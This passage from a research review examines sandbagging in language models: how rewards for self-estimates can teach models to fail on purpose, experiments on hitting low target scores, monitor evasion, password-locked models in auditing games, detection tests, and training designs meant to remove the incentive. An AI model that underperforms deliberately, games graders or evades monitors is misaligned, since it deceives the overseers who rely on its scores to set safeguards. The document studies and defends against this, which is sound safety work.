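| Weak, but overconfident | 70 | 30 | 33 | +40 |

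The comparison flags the last two models, but neither error changes the decision about safeguards. The underconfident model already crosses the threshold on the ordinary test, and the overconfident one is as weak as its score suggests. The comparison doesn't flag the sandbagging model, which is the only one the developer has misjudged.

A 40-point gap is unlikely to be luck. On 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 30% would usually score between about 21% and 39%. It is harder to tell whether the extra training uncovered an ability or taught a new one. A few examples can't teach much, so a large jump suggests that the model already had most of the ability. The difference may not matter for the safeguards, because if a few examples can raise a model's score from 30% to 70%, an attacker who can train the model could do the same.

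A model can match its score to a low self-estimate without keeping count of its score. Suppose it can solve 70 of 100 tasks, but a hackable reward has taught it to give up on anything that looks hard. It gives up on the 30 tasks it can't solve and on 40 that it could have solved, and states a 0% chance of success for each. It solves the other 30 and states 100% for each. Its average estimate and its score are both 30%.

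### Hitting a chosen low score

To stay just under a threshold, a model would need more control, because it would have to steer its overall score. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that models could be prompted or fine-tuned to aim for particular scores.

Newer models are poor at performing at a set level when they are only prompted to do so. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked two frontier models to answer four-option reasoning questions at a set fraction of their ability. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate a weaker one, and could then adjust how strongly that training applied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

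| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 | 72.2 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 | 55.9 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 | 35.6 |

The prompted models' scores barely changed for the first two requests and then fell much too far. Claude scored 1.2% when asked for 20% of its ability, and Gemini also scored 1.2% when asked for 30%. The trained model scored within two points of its targets of about 72%, 54% and 36%.

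However, the trained model's control didn't transfer well to two public benchmarks, where a setting calibrated elsewhere missed its targets by 14.2 points on average. Its multiple-choice errors also looked unnatural. At its lowest scores, it chose the same letter in up to 97% of its new errors. When Gan and colleagues corrected for this bias in one test, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%. But on tasks that involved calling software tools, the model's errors closely resembled those of a naturally weaker model.

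OpenAI found that Astra, a 2026 model, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Astra had lost some of their value because the model so often recognised them as tests. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, also a 2026 model, found no sandbagging.

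None of these results is directly about models that fail tasks in order to match a low estimate of their own abilities. A model that had learned to give up on hard tasks might never write down a reason, so a monitor would find little. Anthropic's result is therefore better evidence against planned sandbagging than against a learned habit of giving up.

An existing correction for refusals might also work on models that underperform to match low estimates of their own ability. Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a model's score can understate its ability. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes to get an upper bound, according to a passage quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. If a model solves 30% of the tasks, declines 55% and gets 15% wrong, its upper bound is 85%. The small models that Tan and colleagues trained failed mostly by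 declining, so the same correction would have raised their scores sharply, provided answers such as "Unknown" counted as refusals. It wouldn't help with a model that writes plausible wrong answers.

### What a team of investigators could find

Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could spot underperformance when they were looking for it. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which evaluations. The evaluations covered reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe.

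In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared one benign model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two correct classifications.

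The false alarms show how easily ordinary behaviour can look suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged one benign model as sandbagging partly because its 49.9% score on a science test seemed too close to half to be an accident. Another benign model was a copy of a small reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, and estimated a 95% chance that it was sandbagging.

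Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying why it was low. The blue team trained most of the suspect models on a single correct solution that a stronger model had written for an evaluation task. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but in a later test, training raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much Oak had been sandbagging.

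Benign models also improved. One gained 10 points on the science test, and the reference model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by memorising one game.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on removing possible sandbagging, because this was easier than proving it. If a model's score then rises, the developer can base decisions about safeguards on the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. But the rise wouldn't establish that a reward for accurate self-estimates taught the model to fail. The results also come from only two sandbagging models, both built from the same original, and password-controlled sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

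### What scores alone can reveal

Outside evaluators often can't train a model or see inside it. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a test for sandbagging that needs only the sequence of scores. In their simulation, an agent faces 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions on each. Every response gets a danger score between 0 and 90. The evaluators shut the agent down if its total reaches a limit. Otherwise they release it for a further period, when it can use its most dangerous action every time. An agent that wants the highest total over both periods will hold back during the evaluation.

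The test compares this agent with an incompetent one that always uses the weakest action. It calculates how probable the observed scores are for each agent and takes the ratio:

probability of the scores if incompetent ÷ probability of the scores if sandbagging

A high ratio suggests incompetence. The most dangerous action scores 90 in 75% of cases and the weakest in 1%, so a single 90 is 75 times as likely to come from the most dangerous action. A score of 0 is 95 times as likely to come from the weakest.

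Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations of each agent. With a limit of 500, the sandbagging agent could get several high scores, and the test separated the two agents almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, the sandbagging agent could score 90 only once. If it also expected 100 steps of freedom afterwards, the test became almost useless, because an agent under such a strict limit has to behave much like an incompetent one.

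Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the limit is, or how long it could act freely after passing. This wouldn't affect a model that fails tasks in order to match its low self-estimates, because its failures don't depend on the limit. Their kind of test also works only if inability and giving up predict different scores. A model that can solve only the easiest 30% of tasks and one that gives up on the other 70% could produce the same record.

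The pattern of failures may not distinguish a sandbagging model from a weak one either. Gan and colleagues found that their trained model got more easy questions wrong and more hard ones right than a naturally weaker model with the same accuracy. But the models that Tan and colleagues trained failed mainly on hard questions, which a weak model also gets wrong.

Extremely low scores on multiple-choice tests are easier to interpret. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method neuropsychologists use to detect faked impairment. People who don't know the answers should score near chance, so a score far below chance suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get about 25 right, and the probability of getting none right is less than one in a trillion. This method would clearly flag Claude's score of 1.2% in the experiment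 by Gan and colleagues.

A test that looks for below-chance scores would usually miss the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness*. When told to underperform, they favoured one answer position instead of avoiding the right answers, which tends to leave a score near chance. The test would also miss a model that stops at 30% accuracy or declines to choose an option.

### Whether further training recovers the full ability

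The essay *the no sandbagging on checkable tasks hypothesis* proposes that, with rare exceptions, developers can train a model to do any task that it is able to do and that they can check. If this is right, an evaluator with good answers and permission to train the model can get a reliable score without working out why the first score was low.

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues tested a harder version of the problem, in which the people restoring the ability have little reliable help. One team trained a model to give plausible but wrong answers to maths, science and programming problems. A second team tried to recover its ability using weaker models as teachers and graders.

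According to The Decoder, an AI news site, supervised training on ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99% of the model's ability. Training on answers from a very weak model recovered only 40% in maths, but reinforcement learning afterwards raised recovery to between 88% and 99% across the subjects tested. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak grader.

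In the example with a 50% threshold, recovering 88% of a true ability of 70% would give a score of about 62%, which is enough to trigger the strict safeguards. But when the model in the experiment could tell training from deployment, it answered well during training and underperformed again afterwards. Recovery then fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, likewise found that reinforcement learning failed to restore ability in models trained to resist it, although supervised training on example solutions quickly restored it.

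A model that had only learned to match low estimates would have no reason to perform well during training and then underperform again later, so its ability should be easier to recover than if it were underperforming deliberately. Reinforcement learning could still fail if the model declined the task every time, because there would be no success to reinforce. Supervised training on a few correct solutions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts.

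The solutions may have to come from the same kind of task as the test. After training on one science solution, Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its hacking score barely changed after training on other subjects. The prompt may also matter. If a model fails only after stating a low estimate, training it on prompts that don't ask for estimates might not fix its failures on prompts that do.

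The biggest limit is the supply of correct answers to train on. Many hacking challenges are easy to check because the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Taylor and colleagues note that for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write an ideal solution to train on. The hypothesis helps least with dangerous tasks whose answers also can't be fully checked without carrying them out.

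### Reasons for doubt

Most models don't start with low estimates of their own capabilities. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated how well it would do. In a second experiment, they offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could complete about half of them. Even when they could see their earlier failures, all the models predicted success more than half the time.

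A reward for accurate estimates gives an overconfident model no reason to fail questions on purpose, because that would make its estimate even less accurate. Barkan and colleagues add that overconfidence makes it hard to hit a chosen low score. Suppose a model is aiming for 30% on a test of 100 questions. It picks 30 questions it is confident it can answer and deliberately fails the rest. If it gets only 80% of those 30 right, it scores 24%. Barkan and colleagues expect such undershooting to be large and probably detectable in current models. The prompted models in Gan and colleagues' experiment undershot the lowest targets but hardly reduced their scores for the higher ones, so overconfidence can't fully explain why they missed their targets.

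This protection may not last. Barkan and colleagues tested models released up to 2025, and within the Claude family the more capable ones were less overconfident. Training on self-estimates is meant to reduce overconfidence, and in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* it sharply lowered the estimates of an agent that usually failed. A model could also be overconfident on average but give low estimates in one area. For example, a model trained to refuse hacking requests might predict failure on a hacking test while overrating itself at ordinary programming.

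Some researchers think the evidence for sandbagging is weaker than it sounds. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, who led one of those projects, studied recordings of his chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs. The paper raises a similar concern about the study by van der Weij and colleagues, who instructed or trained models to underperform. Their results may show only that models do as they are told.

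The same objection applies to OpenAI's finding that Astra can underperform without detection, because OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. These results show what a model can do, but give little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

The objection is weaker against the worry about self-estimates, because that worry doesn't depend on a model having aims of its own. Tan and colleagues' models learned to give up without being told to, because the reward favoured it. The paper's call for control conditions still applies, and Tan and colleagues met it by also training models for correctness alone.

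### Would the habit carry over?

Evaluations don't reward a model for predicting its score correctly, and its performance on a test doesn't normally change its parameters. A model would match a low estimate on a dangerous-capability test only if it had learned to do so in training and the habit extended to tasks it hadn't trained on.

Tan and colleagues' models gave up on test questions of the same kinds as those in their training. The auditing games are better evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the red team didn't train either sandbagging model on the evaluation tasks. Cedar learned to underperform on school maths problems and general text, but also underperformed on science, programming, hacking and tic-tac-toe. Oak learned to underperform on invented hacking tasks and underperformed only on the hacking test. The red team built both from the same model, so the difference came from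 the training.

A developer who rewards accurate self-estimates across many subjects would be using broad training data, as the red team did for Cedar. But Cedar and Oak learned by imitating a weaker model, and neither was rewarded for predicting its results. If such a reward taught a model to fail, the model might do so on any task where it predicts failure, including a dangerous one. Or it might fail only on a certain type of maths problem, in which case a hacking test would be unaffected.

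Even if the habit carried over to these tests, the model's scores might not match its estimates. In Gan and colleagues' experiment, the trained model kept underperforming on other benchmarks, but by the wrong amount. If a model stated 30% on a new test and scored 15%, evaluators would notice the mismatch, though they might attribute it to overconfidence.

Later training could also remove the habit of failing before any evaluation. Training for correctness alone nearly eliminated refusals in two of the models that Tan and colleagues used. Frontier models get a lot of this training, but mostly on ordinary tasks. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous tasks, which suggests that later training would do less to correct a habit of failing on them. Direct evidence for this inference would have to come from a model that learned to fail through a reward for accurate self-estimates and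 then took a dangerous-capability test without that reward.

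## Training designs that reward the estimate without rewarding a matching failure

Two conditions must both hold for a reward for accurate self-estimates to teach a model to fail. The reward must depend on how the model's own attempts turn out, and training must pass that reward back to whatever produced the attempts. The simplest remedy leaves both conditions in place and makes the reward for correctness large enough to outweigh the gain from a matching failure. Weitzman's bonus does the same for tests with partial credit. Making forecasters compete doesn't help when each one predicts its own work. Most of the designs below try to remove one of the two conditions, so they depend less on getting the size of the correctness reward right.

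### Grading against an earlier copy

Yang and colleagues remove the first condition. Before training starts, they have the model attempt each question five times and label the question by whether the model can solve it. One right answer is enough for maths, but multiple-choice science requires three because the model may guess correctly. In training, the model reads a question, writes a short rationale, and chooses to solve the question or delegate it. It earns +1 if the choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The model never attempts the question during this training, and nothing it does later can change the label, so it earns no reward for a later failure.

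The researchers score these choices from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to identifying the questions the model can solve and the ones it can't. Qwen3-4B would score 0.43 on maths if it always chose to solve. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.51 to 0.80 on maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science. The researchers tested the model's ability again after training, so the final scores compare its choices with what it could do by then.

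Across six models, reinforcement learning left average problem-solving accuracy at 100.8% of its original level in maths and 102.0% in science. Supervised training on the bare labels left it at 33.7% in maths and 19.9% in science, where one model kept less than 1% of its accuracy. Because the labels were fixed, neither method rewarded failure, but fixed labels don't protect a model from forgetting. The supervised runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the damage. Later supervised runs were able to use the lower rate and also taught the model a written rationale, but models still lost between 3% and 28% of their accuracy.

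Average accuracy could hide questions that the model had given up on, as it did in some experiments by Tan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues therefore compared labels question by question, before and after reinforcement learning. About 4.5% of the labels changed, compared with the roughly 5.4% that would have changed if the test were repeated on an unchanged model. They also made 32 attempts per question with each version and found a reliable change in only 32 of 4,848 comparisons. This test could have missed small shifts on individual questions, but it would probably have detected the model giving up on a whole class of questions.

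The design requires five attempts per question before training begins, as well as some variety in the model's choices. The Qwen3 models initially chose to solve nearly everything, so every output in a group received the same reward and the algorithm had nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues solved this by training first on questions where 16 outputs included both choices. Without that stage, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of 490 maths questions.

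Their labels also don't express a probability. A model that solves a maths problem one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so it will usually get the label "can solve". That label suits an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do with several tries, but not a user who will see only one answer. A developer who wanted a stated probability could record the share of successful attempts and grade the estimate by its squared distance from that share, while still giving no reward for later failures.

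### When the labels go out of date

Training can change a model's ability, so labels fixed before training may no longer describe it accurately. Yang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B through three passes over the science questions. Under label-only supervised training, its choices increasingly matched the original labels, but its ability collapsed and the choices matched its current ability less and less. A developer who checked only the original labels would have thought the training was working.

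Underestimates matter more than overestimates for dangerous capabilities. If other training makes the model stronger, the old labels will mark as unsolvable some questions that it can now solve, and further training on those labels will teach it to underestimate itself. That doesn't reward failure, but if the developer later switches to a hackable reward, the model will already have low estimates that it could match by failing on purpose.

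The obvious answer is to retest the model between rounds and replace the labels. Yang and colleagues did this only for evaluation, so its effect in training is unknown. But the model could earn more reward by failing while the developer collects labels. On a maths problem that the model solves one time in five, the new label will be "can solve" 67% of the time, so the best choice earns about 0.34 on average. If the model fails every attempt during labelling, the label will always be "can't solve", and delegating will earn 1.

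Ordinary training wouldn't exploit this directly, because the attempts that produce the labels receive no reward. The incentive could return by other routes:

- The developer trains the attempts and the choices together on the same reward, with labels taken from the current attempts.
- The developer keeps whichever version of the model best predicts its own new labels. A version that gives up on borderline problems is easier to predict, so it would tend to win.
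- The model understands the schedule and holds back while the developer collects labels. This would be strategic sandbagging, and it resembles the Soviet factories' response to targets based on past output.

Choosing between versions by problem-solving accuracy first, and by self-assessment second, would deal with the second route.

Changing the reward would deal with more of the problem. In a routing experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing well between solving a question and delegating it. The reward for solving was the small model's success rate on that question, and the reward for delegating was the larger model's success rate minus a fee. They kept both solvers frozen, but suppose a developer updated the small model's success rate between rounds. Failing more often could never raise the model's reward, because it could only lower the reward for solving and would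 leave the reward for delegating unchanged. The protection is weak on questions where delegating is already better. If the small model succeeds 20% of the time, the larger one 80%, and the fee is 0.1, the reward for delegating is 0.7 whether or not the small model keeps its 20%.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the initial model can solve 70 of 100 tasks but has learned to give up on 40 of those, so it solves only 30 and the other 70 are labeled unsolvable. If a choice earns 1 for matching the label and −1 for missing it, a model that chose according to its real ability would match 60 labels and miss 40, for an average reward of 0.2. A model that delegated all 70 tasks labeled unsolvable and attempted the rest would average 1. Training on these labels would therefore teach the model to describe its sandbagging as inability. Sampling more attempts per task wouldn't correct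 the labels if the model gives up every time.

### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* leaves the estimate's reward tied to the model's own attempts but stops that reward from reaching the answer. Its method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), works like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
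2. The answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence earns a penalty equal to its distance from a target. The target is halfway between this attempt's result (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among all attempts at the question.
4. The algorithm calculates one advantage from the answer rewards and another from the confidence rewards.
5. A mask, which labels each token as belonging to one part or the other, applies the first advantage only to the reasoning and answer and the second only to the confidence.

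The model from the opening case succeeds in nine of ten attempts and states 30% each time. Training with a single Brier reward for the whole output favored the failure. If the model states its 30% after answering, DCPO gives the answer tokens +0.33 for each success and −3 for the failure, and gives the confidence tokens −0.33 after each success and +3 after the failure. Training therefore makes the successful answers more likely, and makes "30%" less likely after a success and more likely after a failure.

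Tan and colleagues point out that the confidence penalty isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, it maximizes its reward by stating about 20% confidence on a question it solves 40% of the time, and about 80% on one it solves 60% of the time. The paper's theorem that separate training produces accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the method uses. A developer could keep the mask and replace the penalty with a Brier score.

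The table compares Qwen3-8B's results with those for RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method. The maths figures are averages over five tests and the coding figures over three.

| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Maths calibration error | Coding accuracy (%) | Coding calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4 | 0.372 | 51.4 | 0.287 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 | 48.2 | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 | 51.5 | 0.175 |

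DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mostly in accuracy. It also beat RLCR on the MATH test with two other models, by 7.7 points for a Llama model and 1.6 points for Qwen3-14B. Its lead over correctness-only training in maths overstates its benefit, because the correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it wasn't asked to state a confidence.

These comparisons don't test whether the mask prevents deliberate failure, since RLCR never rewards failure. The earlier trial by Damani and colleagues is better evidence, because training on the Brier score alone destroyed accuracy unless the reward was not applied to the answer.

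The mask applies each reward only to its own tokens, but both rewards update the same parameters, so training the confidence tokens can still accidentally damage the model's problem solving. The protection also depends on the order of the output. If the estimate comes first, it can influence the attempt, and its reward then depends partly on that influence. If stating 0% leads the model to give up, the Brier score rewards that estimate more than an honest 90% followed by a real attempt, so training would favor the estimate that causes the failure. The correctness reward would discourage giving up, but only if the model sometimes succeeded after stating 0%.

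### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues for DCPO partly from a proposition about gradients. According to the proposition, when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are right more often, the direction that improves calibration points against the direction that improves accuracy.

The paper defines the calibration loss as a function of both the model's average confidence, *c*, and its accuracy, *t*, but the proof treats *t* as a constant when calculating the gradient. An overconfident model can close the gap between the two by becoming less confident or more accurate, and the proof covers only the first. The conflict arises because the model can then lower its average confidence by giving confident answers less often, and those are the answers most likely to be right.

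Putting the missing term back changes the result. Take the squared gap (*c* − *t*)² as the loss, which meets the paper's conditions, and let *d* be the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. Following the paper's own steps, the alignment between the two directions becomes

2(*c* − *t*) · *t*(1 − *t*) · (1 − *d*)

A positive value means that the two goals agree. The second and third factors can't be negative, so the sign depends on *c* − *t*. The value is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one, because an underconfident model can close the gap by lowering its accuracy. The paper's formula has the opposite sign in both cases, so it wrongly indicates a conflict for overconfident models and no conflict for underconfident models, where the conflict leads to sandbagging.

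This correction applies to a penalty on the gap between averages. A Brier score on individual answers also rewards predictability, which complicates the comparison. The correction doesn't cast doubt on the measured results, but it leaves RLCR's lower accuracy without a proven explanation. Possible causes include interference within the shared network and RLCR's weak incentive to improve on hard questions.

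### A separate assessor

A developer can avoid interference by leaving the solver unchanged and using a separate predictor to make the estimate. Yang and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the solver's internal activity as the solver processes a question and predicts whether it will succeed. The solver keeps all of its ability because its parameters don't change, and it has no incentive to fail because it receives no reward.

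The probe is a worse judge. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, its scores were 0.14 below those of reinforcement learning in maths and 0.11 below in science:

| Model and subject | Probe | Reinforcement learning on the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.56 | 0.67 |

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested a different assessor, a small network that uses the probabilities the model gave to its tokens as it wrote the answer. The network had a 0.575 chance of rating a random right answer above a random wrong one, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.753 for RLCR.

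A developer who can run two copies of the model can probably avoid much of this loss of accuracy. One copy learns to assess through reinforcement learning, while the other stays frozen and does the solving. Yang and colleagues used frozen solvers this way in their routing experiment. Their training barely changed which questions a model could solve, so an assessor trained from the same model should judge the frozen copy about as well as it judges itself.

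The assessor and solver copies need to match. An assessor trained for an 8-billion-parameter model chose to solve 11 percentage points more questions than a 1.7-billion-parameter solver could answer correctly. Knowing which problems are generally hard isn't enough either. On coding problems, the trained models' choices scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that delegated the problems an unrelated model had failed most often in 32 attempts.

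A separate assessor doesn't reveal existing sandbagging. If the solver already gives up on some tasks, an assessor trained on its results will learn to predict those failures. The developer also has to keep the two rewards separate, because a solver that also received the assessor's reward would again gain by being predictable.

### Confessions

OpenAI has developed a related method for reports about misconduct. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second output, a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty. If the model cheated on the task, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and can also earn the reward for admitting it.

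They expect the model to confess honestly because honesty is usually easier than a convincing lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can instead show how it cheated. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession.

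They tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it on the task, for instance by writing a false word count after each sentence. The same grader judged the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Applied to self-estimates, this arrangement would let a model admit, without losing reward, that it gave up. The reward for confessing would also have to be credited only to the confession's tokens, not the answer's. Barak and colleagues observe that flagrant, intentional misbehavior should be the easiest to confess convincingly. If some of the confession's reward reached the answer's tokens, an obvious failure could earn more than a subtle one, and training would again reward the model for failing.

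The results on sandbagging are mixed. In one test, the prompt tells the model that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, full confessions appeared to become less common on this test, while they became more common on most of the others. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the limit. This partial admission would still be useful to a developer who wants to know whether a score is too low.

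Confessions may be less effective at revealing a learned habit of giving up. Barak and colleagues find that models confess less reliably when their mistakes come from real confusion than when they are deliberate. A model that declines hard questions by habit may not have chosen to underperform, so it may have no such choice to report. It might also admit that it didn't make a full attempt only if asked. Because a confession comes after the answer, it can't prevent the failure it reports.

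### Rewarding a model for judging itself well

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use self-judgment to strengthen other rewards. Their method is called RLMF. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its answer, and its main task is to make these confidences "faithful", meaning that they match how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers the question again. In a separate prompt, the model then predicts how faithful it was. The accuracy of that prediction is

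*Z* = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

The algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of an answer's advantage by 1 + *Z* only when the answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average. It handles rewards for correctness, agreement between confidence and correctness, and formatting separately.

Under this rule, an unfaithful model gains nothing by accurately predicting its own unfaithfulness, which blocks the simplest way to benefit from failure. Liu and colleagues also examine a variant that adds *Z* to the other rewards as a separate term. With that variant, a model could earn *Z* by doing the task badly in a predictable way.

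RLMF can still favor predictable wrong answers, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and states high confidence in it is perfectly faithful. Only the other rewards count against that answer, and the multiplier can make them too small to outweigh its faithfulness reward. Suppose a group has one right and one wrong answer. The right answer earns 0.5 for correctness and 0.6 for faithfulness, and the wrong one earns 1 for faithfulness. Without the multiplier, the right answer has an advantage of +0.05 and the wrong one −0.05. If the model judged the wrong answer's faithfulness perfectly, the multiplier doubles the faithfulness part of that answer's advantage from +0.2 to +0.4. Its total advantage rises to +0.15, so training now favors it over the right answer.

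In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues had each model rate its own answers to the candidate questions, then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 57% across ten sets of questions, compared with 59% for the same training without the multiplier. A Llama model's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to 23% when it was trained on randomly chosen questions. Its Brier score, which here compares the model's consistency with its correctness, improved from 0.31 to 0.18, the best of any Qwen3-8B run in that comparison. But predicting 23% for every question would also score about 0.18 if the model is right 23% of the time. The lower accuracy is enough to explain the better score, even if the model learned nothing about which answers were right.

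Matching failures to low estimates would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that this happened. The Llama model kept its 41% accuracy with random questions, and the results don't show whether Qwen3-8B was declining, answering wrongly or forgetting. However, a developer who chose between these runs by Brier score would have picked the one that lost more than half its accuracy.

### Grading against elicited ability

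Fixed labels fail when the initial model is already sandbagging. A possible fix is to elicit the model's full ability, for example by training a copy on a few correct solutions, and grade estimates against the copy's score. If the model scores 30% on an ordinary test and its elicited copy scores 70%, an estimate of 30% has a squared error of 0.16. Failing more often on the ordinary test wouldn't reduce that error. The developer would discard the copy after measuring it, so training would never reward the copy's failures either.

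No published experiment appears to have trained self-estimates this way. The one-in-five rule for maths labels is a mild version, since it credits a model with its best attempt, but it doesn't help when the model fails consistently.

The accuracy of the labels would depend on the elicitation. A model that resisted elicitation would still get low labels and be rewarded for low estimates. Elicitation can also teach a model something new, as it did for one model in the auditing games. The estimates would then be too high, which is the safer error when deciding how tightly to guard a model. The supply of correct solutions also limits this approach.

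The estimate would also change from describing how the model will do now to how it would do after more training, but a user deciding whether to delegate a question needs the current figure. Developers could ask for both figures and grade the one for current performance against fixed labels. A large difference between the two would be a useful warning.

### Hiding the estimate from the attempt

The other untested proposal is to ask for the estimate in one conversation and have the model attempt the task in another, where it can't see the estimate. This would close the gap in DCPO when the estimate comes first, because stating 0% could no longer cause the model to give up.

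The developer has to train the attempt on correctness alone, as well as hide the estimate from the model during the attempt. If the attempt shares the Brier reward, success is worth 2*q* − 1 more than failure for a stated estimate *q*. When the model can't see *q* during the attempt, the same formula holds with the model's average estimate for that question. If the average is 0.3, failing still earns 0.4 more than succeeding, so training can still teach the model to be bad at questions of that kind.

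Yang and colleagues already separate the estimate from the attempt by collecting solving attempts under a separate prompt. Their finding that ability survived training therefore applies to attempts made without seeing an estimate. An agent that states its chances and then keeps working would see its own estimate and might behave differently. Separate conversations also require extra computation and prevent a model from using its estimate to plan its work, which is one reason to ask for an estimate.

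A developer could combine these measures because they work at different points. The developer could ask for the estimate in a separate conversation that the model can't see during the attempt, grade it against the elicited ability of an earlier copy of the model, and reward the attempt only for correctness. This would remove every direct reward for failing described here, but forgetting, interference and resistance to elicitation would remain.

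| Design | Can failing raise the reward? | What remains | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough correctness reward | No | Little incentive to succeed when confidence is low | Matching its size to the scoring rule | Proved for right-or-wrong tasks; tested in small models |
| Fixed labels | No, unless the developer relabels | Outdated labels; existing sandbagging looks like inability | Repeated attempts before training | Tested by Yang and colleagues; relabelling during training untested |
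| Separate credit by token (DCPO) | No, if confidence comes after the answer | Interference in the shared network | A second reward and a mask | Tested in small models |
| Separate assessor | No, if the solver has no share in its reward | Existing sandbagging looks like inability | Less accurate estimates, or a second copy | Tested with probes and frozen solvers |
| Confessions | No, if their reward never reaches the answer | Habits that the model doesn't recognise | A second output and a grader for it | Tested on misconduct, not on numerical self-estimates |
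| RLMF | Yes, if a wrong answer is faithful and the correctness reward is too small | Predictable wrong answers | Extra prompts and consistency checks | Accuracy held in the main runs and fell sharply in one with random data |
| Grading against elicited ability | No, unless the failures survive elicitation | Labels that are too low or too high | Correct solutions and extra training | Untested |
| Hiding the estimate | Yes, unless the attempt earns only the correctness reward | Unknown behavior when the estimate is visible | Separate conversations; no use of the estimate in planning | Untested as a safeguard |
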